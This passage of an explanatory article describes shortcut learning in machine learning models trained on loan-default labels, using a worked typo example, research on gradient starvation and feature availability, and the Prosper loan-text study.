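# Shortcut learning in models trained on outcomes such as loan default

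## What shortcut learning means when the label is a loan outcome

Shortcut learning happens when a machine learning model picks up a rule that works on its training data but stops working when conditions change. It can arise whenever a lender trains a model on past loans, and it is easiest to see when applicants also write something. Suppose two people with the same income, debts and payment history apply for the same loan. One explains in two tidy sentences that the money is for a new boiler. The other gives the same reason in lower case, with three misspellings. The lender trained its model on thousands of earlier applications, each labeled only with whether the borrower repaid. If careful writers repaid more often in those records, the model will probably rate the second applicant as the greater risk. It is unclear from that rating whether the model has learned something about credit or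 something about spelling.

This kind of training, called supervised learning, uses examples with known answers. Each past loan supplies an input (the income, the debts, the text) and a label, say 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model turns the input into a probability of default. The training procedure compares that probability with the label, adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over the whole file many times. Default is a hard outcome label, meaning a recorded event used as the training target. An overdue bill or a completed job could also be used. The label doesn't record why a borrower defaulted, so a borrower who lost a job and one who forgot the due date are both labelled 1. The model can use any feature that lowers the error, and other things being equal, training favours the one that is easiest to extract from the input.

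Spelling does not itself cause repayment, so if it predicts repayment, something else probably connects the two, most obviously a trait of the borrower such as conscientiousness or education. This is a latent trait if no column of the loan file records it. Misspellings are a surface marker, a visible feature of the input that tends to go with a trait. In a model of default they act as a proxy, a feature that predicts the outcome because it stands in for something else. A core feature is one whose relation to the outcome should hold when conditions change. Monthly debt payments relative to monthly income are a plausible example, since a borrower who owes more each month than they earn will struggle in almost any year. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change, and a model can build one from any feature.

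*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term its current sense. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that "perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions, and it applies the term to several failures that researchers had treated separately. One image classifier recognised cows by the grass around them and failed on cows at the beach. Another detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by identifying which hospital had taken the scan, for instance from a metal token in the picture, and combining that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. The pneumonia case is closer to lending because, among those hospitals, where a patient was scanned did predict whether they had the disease.

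Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that performed around Germany in the early 1900s and tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was watching the questioner, whose posture tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when his view was blocked. Nobody had cheated, and the posture was a reliable cue as long as the questioner knew the answer and Hans could see them.

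### From trait to repayment, and from trait to marker

Loan text predicts repayment through two links. A trait influences whether a person repays (the trait–repayment link), and the same trait influences some surface marker in what the person submits (the trait–marker link). The model receives the marker and, in training, the repayment record, but it never receives the trait.

For a trait with two values the arithmetic is short, provided that misspellings carry no information about repayment beyond what they reveal about the trait:

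P(default | misspellings) = P(default | careful) × P(careful | misspellings) + P(default | careless) × P(careless | misspellings)

In each product, the first factor describes the link between the trait and repayment, and the second describes the link between the trait and the marker. The model learns only the total on the left. If that total later turns out to be wrong, inspecting the model won't show which link no longer holds.

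There is decent evidence that such traits matter for household finances. *Noncognitive abilities and financial distress*, a study of a representative household panel in the Netherlands, found that people in the bottom fifth for emotional stability and conscientiousness were ten times as likely to be in financial distress as those in the top fifth. The direction of the relationship is clear enough, but comparing extremes makes a trait look more useful than it is for the many applicants in the middle, and financial distress is broader than default on one loan.

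There is less evidence for the link between the trait (conscientiousness) and its marker (grammar errors). *Grammar Matters* (Bleske-Rechek, 2019) reports an experiment in which adults read one of three versions of a job application letter, identical in content but with zero, two or four grammar errors per hundred words. Readers of the letters with errors rated the applicant as less capable and less hard-working. The experiment didn't test whether such judgments are correct, and the study only proposes that grammar and conscientiousness are actually related. Loan requests that borrowers wrote on the American lending site Prosper provide more direct evidence on that question.

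Either link can fail through distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a model trained on salaried workers scores students. A new population or economy particularly threatens the trait–repayment link. The Dutch study attributes most of the gap in distress to poor financial choices and a lack of financial insight, and less of it to differences in exposure to income shocks. So when a town's main employer closes, and careful and careless people lose their wages together, carefulness should predict repayment less well than before.

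The link between trait and marker fails when people change how they produce the input. If an applicant uses an AI system to correct the spelling in her explanation, her income, habits and risk stay the same. If everyone does this, P(careful | clean text) falls to the share of careful people among all applicants, and clean text no longer helps the lender identify careful applicants. A writing tool can become available in an afternoon, whereas populations and economies usually change over months or years.

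Two studies differ on how much trait information survives such rewriting. In *Secret Keepers*, Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues (2024) had three language models rewrite texts by writers whose personality, age, politics and other traits were on record. Classifiers predicted the traits only slightly less well from the rewritten texts, and significant drops were infrequent. In a larger study, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting kept the content largely intact but cut the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50% and made writers' traits harder to predict.

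The kind of rewriting matters too. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether a program could still tell which of 50 bloggers had written a post after an AI system had reworked it for clarity and professionalism. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 15%, whereas a conventional grammar corrector lowered it by only about 15 points. Identifying an author is a different task from judging whether an author is conscientious, so the figures do not apply to credit models. If a credit model relies on misspellings, a grammar corrector would be enough to remove the marker.

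### Useful information or shortcut

Lenders have practical reasons to want the information a text conveys. Economists distinguish hard information, which is numerical and verifiable, from soft information, which comes from conversation or free text. In *Information*, Liberti and Petersen (2018) give the example of a lender who can document that a borrower paid her bills on time but cannot fully document that she is honest. There is no sharp line between the two kinds. Credit bureaus in nineteenth-century America condensed the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers into ratings that a distant seller could use, which Liberti and Petersen call hardening. A model that turns a loan request into a risk score hardens information in much the same way.

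They add a condition, though, that text models may not meet. A score from one to five for honesty is hard information only if a 3 means the same to everyone, regardless of how the score was collected. A count of misspellings is a number, but its meaning depends on the applicant's keyboard and language, and on whether the applicant typed unaided.

The lender still has a strong case. The trait does predict repayment, the marker carries some information about the trait, and an applicant with no credit history may have little else to show. A feature can also help predict repayment without causing it. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show that adding features can make predictions worse when the recorded label differs systematically from the outcome of interest. This contradicts a widely held view that a modeller should use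 every available feature, because helpful ones improve the forecast and useless ones do no harm. Their main example is the use of arrest as a stand-in for crime. Knowing that someone lives in a heavily policed district improves forecasts of arrest but can worsen forecasts of offending. They find that extra features generally help when the label differs from the truth only by random noise. Default is close to what a lender cares about, so this objection applies less strongly to lenders than to courts.

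The critic objects that a marker such as spelling can change without the risk of default changing. An applicant who corrects her spelling is no more likely to repay, and one who writes in a second language is no more likely to default than a native speaker with the same habits and finances. On this view, a model that changes its estimate in either case has taken a shortcut, however well it predicted defaults last year.

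Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that there is no unified formal definition and sets out a causal one, under which a feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the label is non-causal and so unreliable once the process behind the data changes. Misspellings clearly qualify. A record of bills paid on time may also qualify, since it is largely a sign of what the borrower is like and only in small part a cause of the next payment. Few critics would want lenders to discard payment history, which differs from misspellings in that it is hard to fake.

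Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, offer a definition that fits the dispute better. They split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. In deployment it carries none. In the boiler example, with finances as the core part:

- in training, default depends on misspellings even among applicants with the same finances;
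- in deployment, among applicants with the same finances, default is independent of misspellings.

A lender and a critic can both accept the first line of the definition, but they disagree about the second, which is a claim about future applicants. The definition is also all-or-nothing, while a real marker may lose only half its predictive value.

### Why a good test score leaves the matter open

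Lenders commonly test a model on held-out loans, a random part of the same file that was left out of training. A standard score is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Suppose there are five held-out loans, and the model gave the two defaulters risks of 30% and 10% and the three repayers risks of 20%, 8% and 5%. Of the six possible pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, the model ranks five correctly, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 83%. The pair it gets wrong is the defaulter at 10% and the repayer at 20%.

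The AUC counts the pairs of loans a model orders correctly, regardless of which features it uses. Borrowers in held-out loans from the same months typed their requests the same way as borrowers in the training data, so any ranking accuracy a model gains from misspellings counts in full toward its AUC. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Each shape always appeared in the same corners, so the network could have used position as well as shape or the number of white pixels. All three rules succeed on test pictures with the same layout. The network had learned position, which became clear only when the researchers moved the shapes and its performance fell to chance.

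Tanaka and colleagues measured the gap in a field far from lending. Their model predicted which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. They then stretched the scale of the test problems, which changed the model's inputs but not how the algorithms behaved. The model's R², roughly the share of variation in the results it explains, fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A rival model that used only features unaffected by the stretching scored 0.45 both times, so the fragile model had looked almost twice as good on the ordinary test. A lender can fairly reply that the fragile model is the better one if the scale never changes in practice. Testing on loans from a later period would reveal the fragility only if the change has already happened by then.

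Held-out loans have a second defect, which would remain even if applicants never changed how they write. A lender sees repayment only for the loans it granted, so past decisions determine who has a default record. This gap in the data is known as the selective labels problem. It can arise even though a default record, unlike a hiring decision, doesn't contain a recruiter's opinion. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss, learned from past human decisions and came to prefer men, sometimes inferring gender from the names of women's colleges. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for judging a new system come from the same decision process that the system should improve. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*,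 explain that a bank's tests on approved applicants are therefore a misleading guide to everyone who applies.

A loan officer who dislikes sloppy letters might approve their writers only when there is other strong evidence in their favor, such as a reassuring interview. The sloppy writers who received loans will then have repaid rather well, and a model trained on those loans could learn that misspellings are harmless or even a good sign. Among the applicants the officer rejected, misspellings may be a bad sign.

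In 2012 data from the American platform LendingClub, *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) counts 53,367 issued loans and 337,277 rejected applications, so repayment is visible for only about one application in seven. Lenders have long used reject inference, a family of methods described in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), to fill in the missing outcomes by reweighting the accepted borrowers or extrapolating from them. These methods are reliable only to the extent that refused applicants resemble accepted ones with the same visible features.

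Mansouri gives an example of what can go wrong without such an assumption. Outcomes are visible for a quarter of a population, and half of those outcomes are defaults. One model predicts that everybody repays, and another predicts that everybody defaults. Both models are wrong on half of the visible cases. If all the hidden people would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the second about 87.5%. If they would all have defaulted, the figures swap. More data from the same process does not help. A lender could add decades of approved loans and still not know how the sloppy writers it refused would have repaid.

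## Why training favours a feature that is easy to read

Suppose a lender approved all 1,000 loan applications it received and knows how each loan ended, so its data has no selective labels problem. A model trained on this data can still learn a shortcut.

### A thousand borrowers and one typo flag

Suppose half of the borrowers are careful. Of these, 10% default and 20% make typos in their application. The other half are careless. Of these, 30% default and 80% make typos. Within each half, typos and default are independent, so a careful borrower who makes typos is as likely to repay as a careful borrower who doesn't. The file records typos and defaults but not carefulness.

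The 500 applications with typos come from 100 careful and 400 careless borrowers. Of these borrowers, 10 + 120 = 130 default, a rate of 26%. The 500 clean applications come from 400 careful and 100 careless borrowers, of whom 40 + 30 = 70 default, a rate of 14%. If the typo flag is the model's only input, these two rates are the best predictions it can make, and training will bring its predictions close to them. Typos then nearly double a borrower's predicted risk, even though they make no difference to repayment within either the careful or the careless group.

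A yes/no flag leaves many pairs of borrowers tied, and the AUC counts a tie as half a success. That gives a short formula:

AUC = 1/2 + (share of defaulters with typos − share of repayers with typos) / 2

Of the 200 defaulters, 130 made typos (65%), and of the 800 repayers, 370 did (46.25%). The typo flag therefore has an AUC of 59.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. If the lender could record carefulness itself, the AUC would be 65.6%, so the typo flag gives three fifths of the improvement over guessing that carefulness would give.

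Now every applicant gets a tool that removes typos. Careful and careless borrowers default at the same rates as before. The model receives 1,000 clean applications and predicts 14% for each, or 140 defaults in all, and 200 borrowers default. Its AUC is 50%, because it gives everyone the same score. (Real tools may stop short of this extreme, and researchers have measured their effect by having ChatGPT rewrite loan requests.)

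The outcome is worse if only careless borrowers use the tool. The 100 applications that still contain typos then all come from careful borrowers, who default at 10%. The other 900 applicants include every careless borrower and default at 21%. The model still predicts 26% for applications with typos and 14% for clean ones, so it ranks the two groups in the wrong order and its AUC is 46.9%. A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted risk above 20% would turn away the 100 with typos, the group with the lower default rate.

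| Who uses the tool | Default rate with typos | Default rate without typos | AUC of the typo flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 26% | 14% | 59.4% |
| Everyone | no such applications | 20% | 50.0% |
| Only the careless | 10% | 21.1% | 46.9% |
| Only the careful | 30% | 13.3% | 62.5% |

The last row shows that a writing tool does not necessarily make the model's ranking worse. If mainly careful people run a spelling check, the remaining typos identify careless borrowers more reliably than before. The effect on the ranking depends on who adopts the tool, which a lender can't tell from its old data.

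In all four rows, the trait–repayment link is intact and only the trait–marker link has changed. A recession in which careful borrowers also default at 30% would produce the same 50% by changing the trait–repayment link instead. The lender could tell the two failures apart by counting typos on the day the applications arrive, long before the first default. In the recession, half of the applications still contain typos, whereas after universal rewriting none do.

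### The gradient of the logistic loss

A real loan file also contains core features, and a model could in principle use those and ignore the typos. How much weight each feature gets depends on the training procedure. The simplest case is logistic regression, which multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ, adds the results to a score z, and converts the score to a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

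For a borrower with outcome y (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the logistic loss is

L = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

A defaulter whom the model rated at 90% adds 0.11 to the loss, and one whom it rated at 10% adds 2.30. Training changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The derivative of L with respect to z is p − y, and the derivative of z with respect to wⱼ is xⱼ, so the gradient is

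∂L/∂wⱼ = (p − y) xⱼ

Each training step moves wⱼ by a small constant times the average of (y − p)xⱼ over the borrowers, so larger values of xⱼ produce larger steps. For any one borrower, all features share the same error, y − p. If the model gives a defaulter a 50% chance of default, the error is 0.5. If the typo flag has already raised that prediction to 95%, the error is 0.05, and the borrower contributes a tenth as much to the change in the weight on a core feature such as debt burden.

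The effect is only partial in the typo example. A new column could record the trait perfectly, with +1 for careless and −1 for careful; a very complete payment history might come close. When the model has learned only the overall default rate of 20%, careless borrowers default 10 points more often than it predicts and careful ones 10 points less often, so the average push on the new column's weight is 0.10. Once the model has also learned the typo flag, its predictions average 23.6% for careless borrowers and 16.4% for careful ones. The gap falls to 6.4 points on each side and the push to 0.064, so the typo flag has removed 36% of the signal from which the model could learn the better feature. On average, it would remove none of the signal for a core feature unrelated to typos.

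In this small case the damage is also temporary. Logistic regression has a single best solution when no combination of features perfectly separates defaulters from repayers. Training would first raise the weight on typos, then bring it back to zero as the weight on the trait column caught up. The damage can last if, for example, training stops early or the model is flexible enough to reach a low loss in another way.

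*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for the lasting version of this effect. In its example, every member of a class has one feature and only some have another. Either feature alone identifies the class with certainty, but a trained network is not confident about a case that has only the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), researchers trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could just separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, several standard forms of regularisation and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate as well. The paper also proves that, in a simplified, linearised network with two coupled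 features, strengthening the stronger feature makes the trained network respond less to the weaker one. Ignoring weaker features protects the model from overfitting as long as the dominant feature keeps its relation to the label.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that plain logistic regression can also suffer lasting damage. They generated 1,000 examples with 300 columns. One column gave the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time and had values ten times as large. The other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training data, but its accuracy fell below 40% when the researchers reversed the shortcut so that it agreed with the label only 10% of the time. A model that used only the exact column would still have been 100% accurate.

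This happens because the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow, even after the model has classified every example correctly. Training approaches the solution that uses the smallest weights to put every example at least a given distance, called the margin, on the correct side of the boundary. Because the shortcut has large values, a small weight on it is enough for nine examples in ten. The model fits the noise in the remaining examples, in effect memorising them. A text model has thousands of word features that it could use in the same way as the noise columns, so a lender shouldn't assume that a good core feature in the file will keep the model from relying on typos.

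### Predictivity and availability

In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, the shortcut was less accurate than the exact column and much larger. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies these two properties separately. It defines predictivity as how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability as how easily a model can extract the feature from the input.

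Their synthetic data had two classes and two features, a core feature and a shortcut, each tending to be positive in one class and negative in the other. The sign of the core feature matched the class 90% of the time. They varied the shortcut's match rate between 50% and 90%, and gave the two features a correlation of 0.6 within each class. To produce an input of 100 numbers, they multiplied each feature by its own random direction and by a scale factor, then added the two results. Raising the shortcut's scale factor made the shortcut more available without adding any information about the class. In further experiments, they kept the scales equal and made the core feature harder to read by passing it through layers of random nonlinear transformations, which they call nesting.

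A fair measure has to allow for the fact that, with correlated features, some use of the shortcut can be correct. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They took 900 test points spread evenly over all combinations of the two features and defined, up to a scaling constant:

- reliance = agreement with a rule that uses only the shortcut − agreement with a rule that uses only the core feature;
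- shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

Bias is measured on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means that the network uses the shortcut exactly as much as the statistics justify. One of the trained networks scored 0.53.

When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even though it was the worse predictor. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, networks with more layers were more biased towards it. Networks also relied more on the feature that was less deeply nested.

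Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create it. This happened with both tanh units and ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and set negative ones to zero. The result for linear networks seems to contradict Puli and colleagues, whose linear model failed badly. The results probably differ because the inputs in the later experiment contained no noise columns, so a linear model could not memorise the exceptions.

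Hermann and colleagues also derived the pattern mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, with some approximations. In the linear network, a feature's scale, a, does not affect how sensitive the predictions are to it. In the ReLU network, the predictions are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger a × μ, where μ is the distance of the feature's class averages from zero and rises with predictivity. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time, μ is about 1.28, and for a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, it is about 1.04. By this formula, the predictions are more sensitive to the shortcut once its scale exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core feature, a much smaller ratio than the 64 in the experiment.

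Tests on pictures gave similar results. When an image contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, ResNet-18, a standard network, relied more on the larger shape, even when that shape's colour predicted the class less reliably. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong habitat fell much further than the optimal classifier's as the background became more predictive. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising the bird.

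In a loan request, text length and misspellings are plausibly the features that are easy to read, since a model can detect them from a count or single words. To judge whether the applicant's repayment plan is realistic, the model would have to combine an amount, a date and a source of income from different sentences.

### A theorem about the XOR model

LaBonte and Muthukumar (June 2026) present a proof about a feature that depends on a combination of inputs in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from one small random batch of examples at a time.

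Each input in their setup is a list of d values, each +1 or −1. The first two values determine the label, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule, the exclusive or (XOR), is the signal. Neither value alone gives any information about the label, just as the position of one switch does not tell you whether a lamp with two switches is on. The third value is the spurious feature, which equals the label in all but a minority share λ of the data. The remaining values are random. The model is a two-layer ReLU network, trained on the logistic loss with fresh examples in every batch.

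The theorem covers shortcuts that fail on very few examples. As d grows, the trained network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and zero on the minority. Guessing would give 50% on the minority, so the network's predictions are following the third value almost every time. This happens after the network has seen roughly enough data to learn the XOR rule if there were no spurious feature.

In the proof, the network's weights on both features grow geometrically at first, but the spurious feature also gets a direct push from the start. The corresponding push on the signal is smaller by a factor of about √d, because the signal involves two inputs at once. The network soon classifies the majority correctly and by a wide margin. Each example's contribution to the gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is its margin, so the majority's contributions shrink exponentially. This slows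 the growth of the spurious feature, and slows that of the signal far more. The proof thus extends the starvation argument to a nonlinear network during full training of both layers.

The assumptions are narrow. The share of exceptions λ has to shrink faster than 1/log d, so that in the limit there are none. The data are strings of plus and minus ones, the labels contain no errors, there is one signal and one spurious feature, and the network has two layers. When λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation but no full proof. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, some neurons picked up the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others went on tracking the spurious feature. For a single idealised neuron, the signal grows at the rate

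R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

which is about 0.40 with one exception in ten and 0.09 with one in a hundred. For strong shortcuts, then, the exceptions largely determine how quickly the network learns the signal.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) had already reported most of this from experiments on similar data with a complex core feature and a simpler spurious one. Easier spurious features delayed learning of the core feature, and the network kept the spurious feature after learning the core one. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove the delay for their setting, but they show only in simulations that the network retains the shortcut in a separate group of neurons.

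### Where in a network the shortcut sits

If a shortcut occupied one layer, an engineer could replace that layer. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested whether shortcuts are localized this way in image classifiers. They trained each network on clean data and on skewed data, in which an irrelevant cue, such as a faint digit in the corner of the picture, nearly always went with the label. Training ResNet-18 on birds in matching habitats, instead of on clean data, raised its error rate on clean bird photographs from 2.1% to 18.2%.

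Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and built two kinds of hybrid. In the first, they trained the early blocks on clean data and the later blocks on skewed data, and used any fall in error to measure how far the early blocks had encoded the spurious feature. In the second, they trained the early blocks on skewed data and the later blocks on clean data, and used the remaining error to measure how much of the core features the early blocks had lost. They call this loss forgetting.

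No single block accounted for all of the encoding or all of the forgetting. In most cases, nearly all the encoding happened in the blocks before the last, and its exact location depended on the cue. Networks encoded the digit fairly early, but they encoded a correlation between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces mainly in the fifth block. Forgetting was concentrated at the end of the network. When only the last layer was trained on clean data and all earlier layers on skewed data, between 67% and 88% of the added error disappeared. Evidently the earlier layers still contained the core features, but a last layer trained on skewed data did not use them. Some repair methods therefore retrain only the last layer.

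In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found a comparable division in a text classifier. They planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name always accompanied positive reviews and another negative ones, then trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. They traced the shortcut by swapping internal signals between runs. The model's first processing layer retrieves information about the name, and a few attention heads in the late layers read that information and push the output towards a label. (An attention head moves information from one word position to another.) Transplanting the signals along this path reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so a good part of the effect depends on other parts of the model.

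### From images and toy data to loan texts

None of these experiments used loans, and most used pictures or artificial data. For text, the best evidence on availability comes from Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*. They fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the training sets, a superficial feature such as sentence length or a particular word was correlated with grammaticality. They measured how easily each model could extract the superficial and grammatical features, and how many counterexamples it needed before it relied on grammar alone. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the superficial one, the fewer counterexamples the model needed, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. Where the grammatical feature was easier to extract, models used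 it even if the training data didn't favour it over the superficial one.

This is a correlation across 20 artificial datasets, and Lovering and colleagues do not claim that ease of extraction causes the preference. But it fits what others find in ordinary text classifiers. For example, *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT and a related model rely on word overlap. The correlation also suggests that a larger pre-trained model could be less prone to shortcuts in loan requests, if it can extract the meaning of a repayment plan as easily as the spelling.

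The experiments resemble lending less closely in the strength of the shortcut. Their misleading feature usually agreed with the label in at least 85% of cases, whereas in the typo example, flagging everyone with typos as a defaulter would be right for 560 borrowers in 1,000. Weak shortcuts do less harm. Eshuijs and colleagues found that names in 0.3% of the training reviews cut accuracy by 33 points on reviews where the name pointed the wrong way. When names appeared in 0.1% of reviews and only 80% of those matched the expected label, the drop was 4 points. A loan model is therefore unlikely to ignore debt burden entirely because of a few misspellings, but it could quite plausibly give misspellings somewhat more weight than they deserve.

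The largest difference from loan default is that in the XOR model and the grammar experiments, the core feature determines the label, so there is no statistical reason to use anything else. Puli and colleagues distinguish such tasks from those in which the best possible predictor on the training data uses the shortcut. Loan default is the second kind of task. No column in the data determines whether a borrower will lose a job next spring, and as long as carefulness isn't recorded, typos help predict default. Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that favour equal margins on all examples, which help when a perfect feature exists. They would be a poor fit for loan default, where even an ideal model's predictions are much more certain for some borrowers than for others.

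The theorems about SGD may not hold for language models, because developers usually train these with Adam. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with small gradients still moves. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on a simple dataset, plain gradient descent learns a straight boundary from one feature, while a simplified version of Adam uses both features. On four benchmarks, two of them text collections, Adam also gave better worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. So a lender who fine-tunes a language model may see less starvation than the SGD results imply. Neither optimiser would change the 26% and 14% in the typo example, because those are the true default rates in the file.

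## Loan requests on Prosper: words, personality and default

Prosper is an American website where private lenders fund personal loans. In its early years, borrowers could write an explanation of why they wanted the money. In *When Words Sweat*, Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019) tested whether these explanations help to predict default, and later research on loan text builds on their study. Their reasoning is the same as in the typo example: people's traits and circumstances affect both how they write and whether they repay. The researchers had the text and repayment record for every funded loan, but no measure of any borrower's personality.

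Netzer and colleagues open with two imaginary borrowers who have the same finances and want $2,000 to repair a roof. One mentions a long marriage and "two wonderful boys", promises to pay the money back and asks God to bless the lender. The other says that the roof is leaking and that she pays all her bills on time. From the wording alone, they estimate that the first borrower is about eight times as likely to default. Most real pairs of requests differ far less.

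### The requests and the model

Netzer and colleagues collected 122,479 loan requests made on Prosper from April 2007 to October 2008, of which lenders funded 19,446. Borrowers at that time asked for between $1,000 and $25,000 and named the highest interest rate they would accept, and lenders then bid against each other on the rate. The loans ran for at most three years, so every outcome is known. The paper gives a default rate of 35%, but its summary statistics show that 66.9% of loans were repaid, which implies a rate of 33%. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024) report in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* that 35.3% of 19,484 loans from the same months defaulted, so 35% is probably right.

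The period was unusual. Regulatory scrutiny stopped Prosper's lending from October 2008 to July 2009, according to Balyuk and Davydenko's *Internet Appendix for Reintermediation in FinTech*. Many of the loans also came due during the recession, so the results describe who repaid in a bad economy.

Netzer and colleagues turned each request into numbers of five kinds:

- the length of the title and of the description, which averaged 208 words;
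- the share of words with six or more letters;
- a reading-level score called SMOG, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand the text;
- the number of misspellings that a spell checker found, on average 2.4 per request;
- the frequency of 1,052 words and two-word combinations, each of which occurred in at least 400 requests.

For the last kind, they first cut words to their stems, so that "borrower" and "borrowing" both count as "borrow". They then weighted each frequency by how rare the word is:

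weight = (share of the request's words) × (1 + log(number of requests / number of requests with the word))

A word that makes up 2% of a request gets a weight of 0.02 if every request contains it and 0.066 if only one request in ten does.

The model combines two logistic regressions, each with a penalty on large coefficients, and three collections of decision trees. The researchers trained all five on 80% of the training loans. They then fitted another logistic regression on the other 20% to determine how much weight to give each model's prediction. One of the penalised regressions received more than half of the total weight.

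The researchers tested the combined model with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the loans at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each group had been the test set once. They did this with ten different random splits, which gave 100 test results.

### How much the text added

The model that used only the text had an AUC of 66.69%. The model that used only financial and demographic data had an AUC of 70.72%, and the model that used both had 72.60%. The combined model did better in all 100 tests.

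| Credit grade | Text only | Financial and demographic data | Both | Relative gain from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (E, HR) | 61.78% | 62.62% | 65.61% | 4.77% |
| Medium (B, C, D) | 62.84% | 65.75% | 68.06% | 3.51% |
| High (AA, A) | 72.34% | 77.38% | 78.88% | 1.94% |
| All | 66.69% | 70.72% | 72.60% | 2.64% |

The 2.64% gain is relative to the AUC without text, and in absolute terms it is 1.9 percentage points. Text alone predicts default 16.7 points better than guessing, so most of its information about default must overlap with what the lender already knows from the credit file. For example, a borrower with heavy debts will have a poor credit grade and will often write about debts too. The text was most useful for borrowers with low grades, whose financial data predicted default least well.

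Netzer and colleagues also estimated what the gain is worth in money. For a loan of $1,000 with repayment probability p and three years' interest I, they calculated

expected profit = p × I + (1 − p) × (0.25 × I − $750)

The second bracket assumes that a borrower who defaults has first repaid a quarter of the loan. At the average rate of 18% a year, with simple interest, a repaid loan earns $540 and a defaulted one loses $615, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of about 53%. The researchers ranked the loans by expected profit, once with the text and once without, took the best 1,000 from each ranking, and calculated each set's profit from the actual defaults. The set chosen with the text earned $57,571 more on an investment of $1 million.

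That financial gain is large for a 1.9-point improvement in AUC, partly because a lender who picks only the best 1,000 of 19,446 loans needs the model to be accurate only at the top of the ranking. The gain accrues over three years, and Netzer and colleagues call their calculation back-of-the-envelope. It covers only loans that lenders had funded. The model also recommended 21,631 of the 103,033 requests that lenders had turned down, but nobody knows how those borrowers would have repaid.

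The splits were random, so the AUC is good evidence that the text predicted default on Prosper in 2007 and 2008. But like any score on held-out data, it can't show whether the model relies on shortcuts.

### What the demographic controls rule out

Words could predict default simply because they reveal a borrower's age, gender or race. American law forbids lenders to use these characteristics, but the researchers included them in the model without text so that adding the text would improve predictions only if it carried other information. Human coders recorded gender, race and one of three age brackets from borrowers' profile pictures. The model without text also included the borrower's region, home ownership, credit grade and final interest rate.

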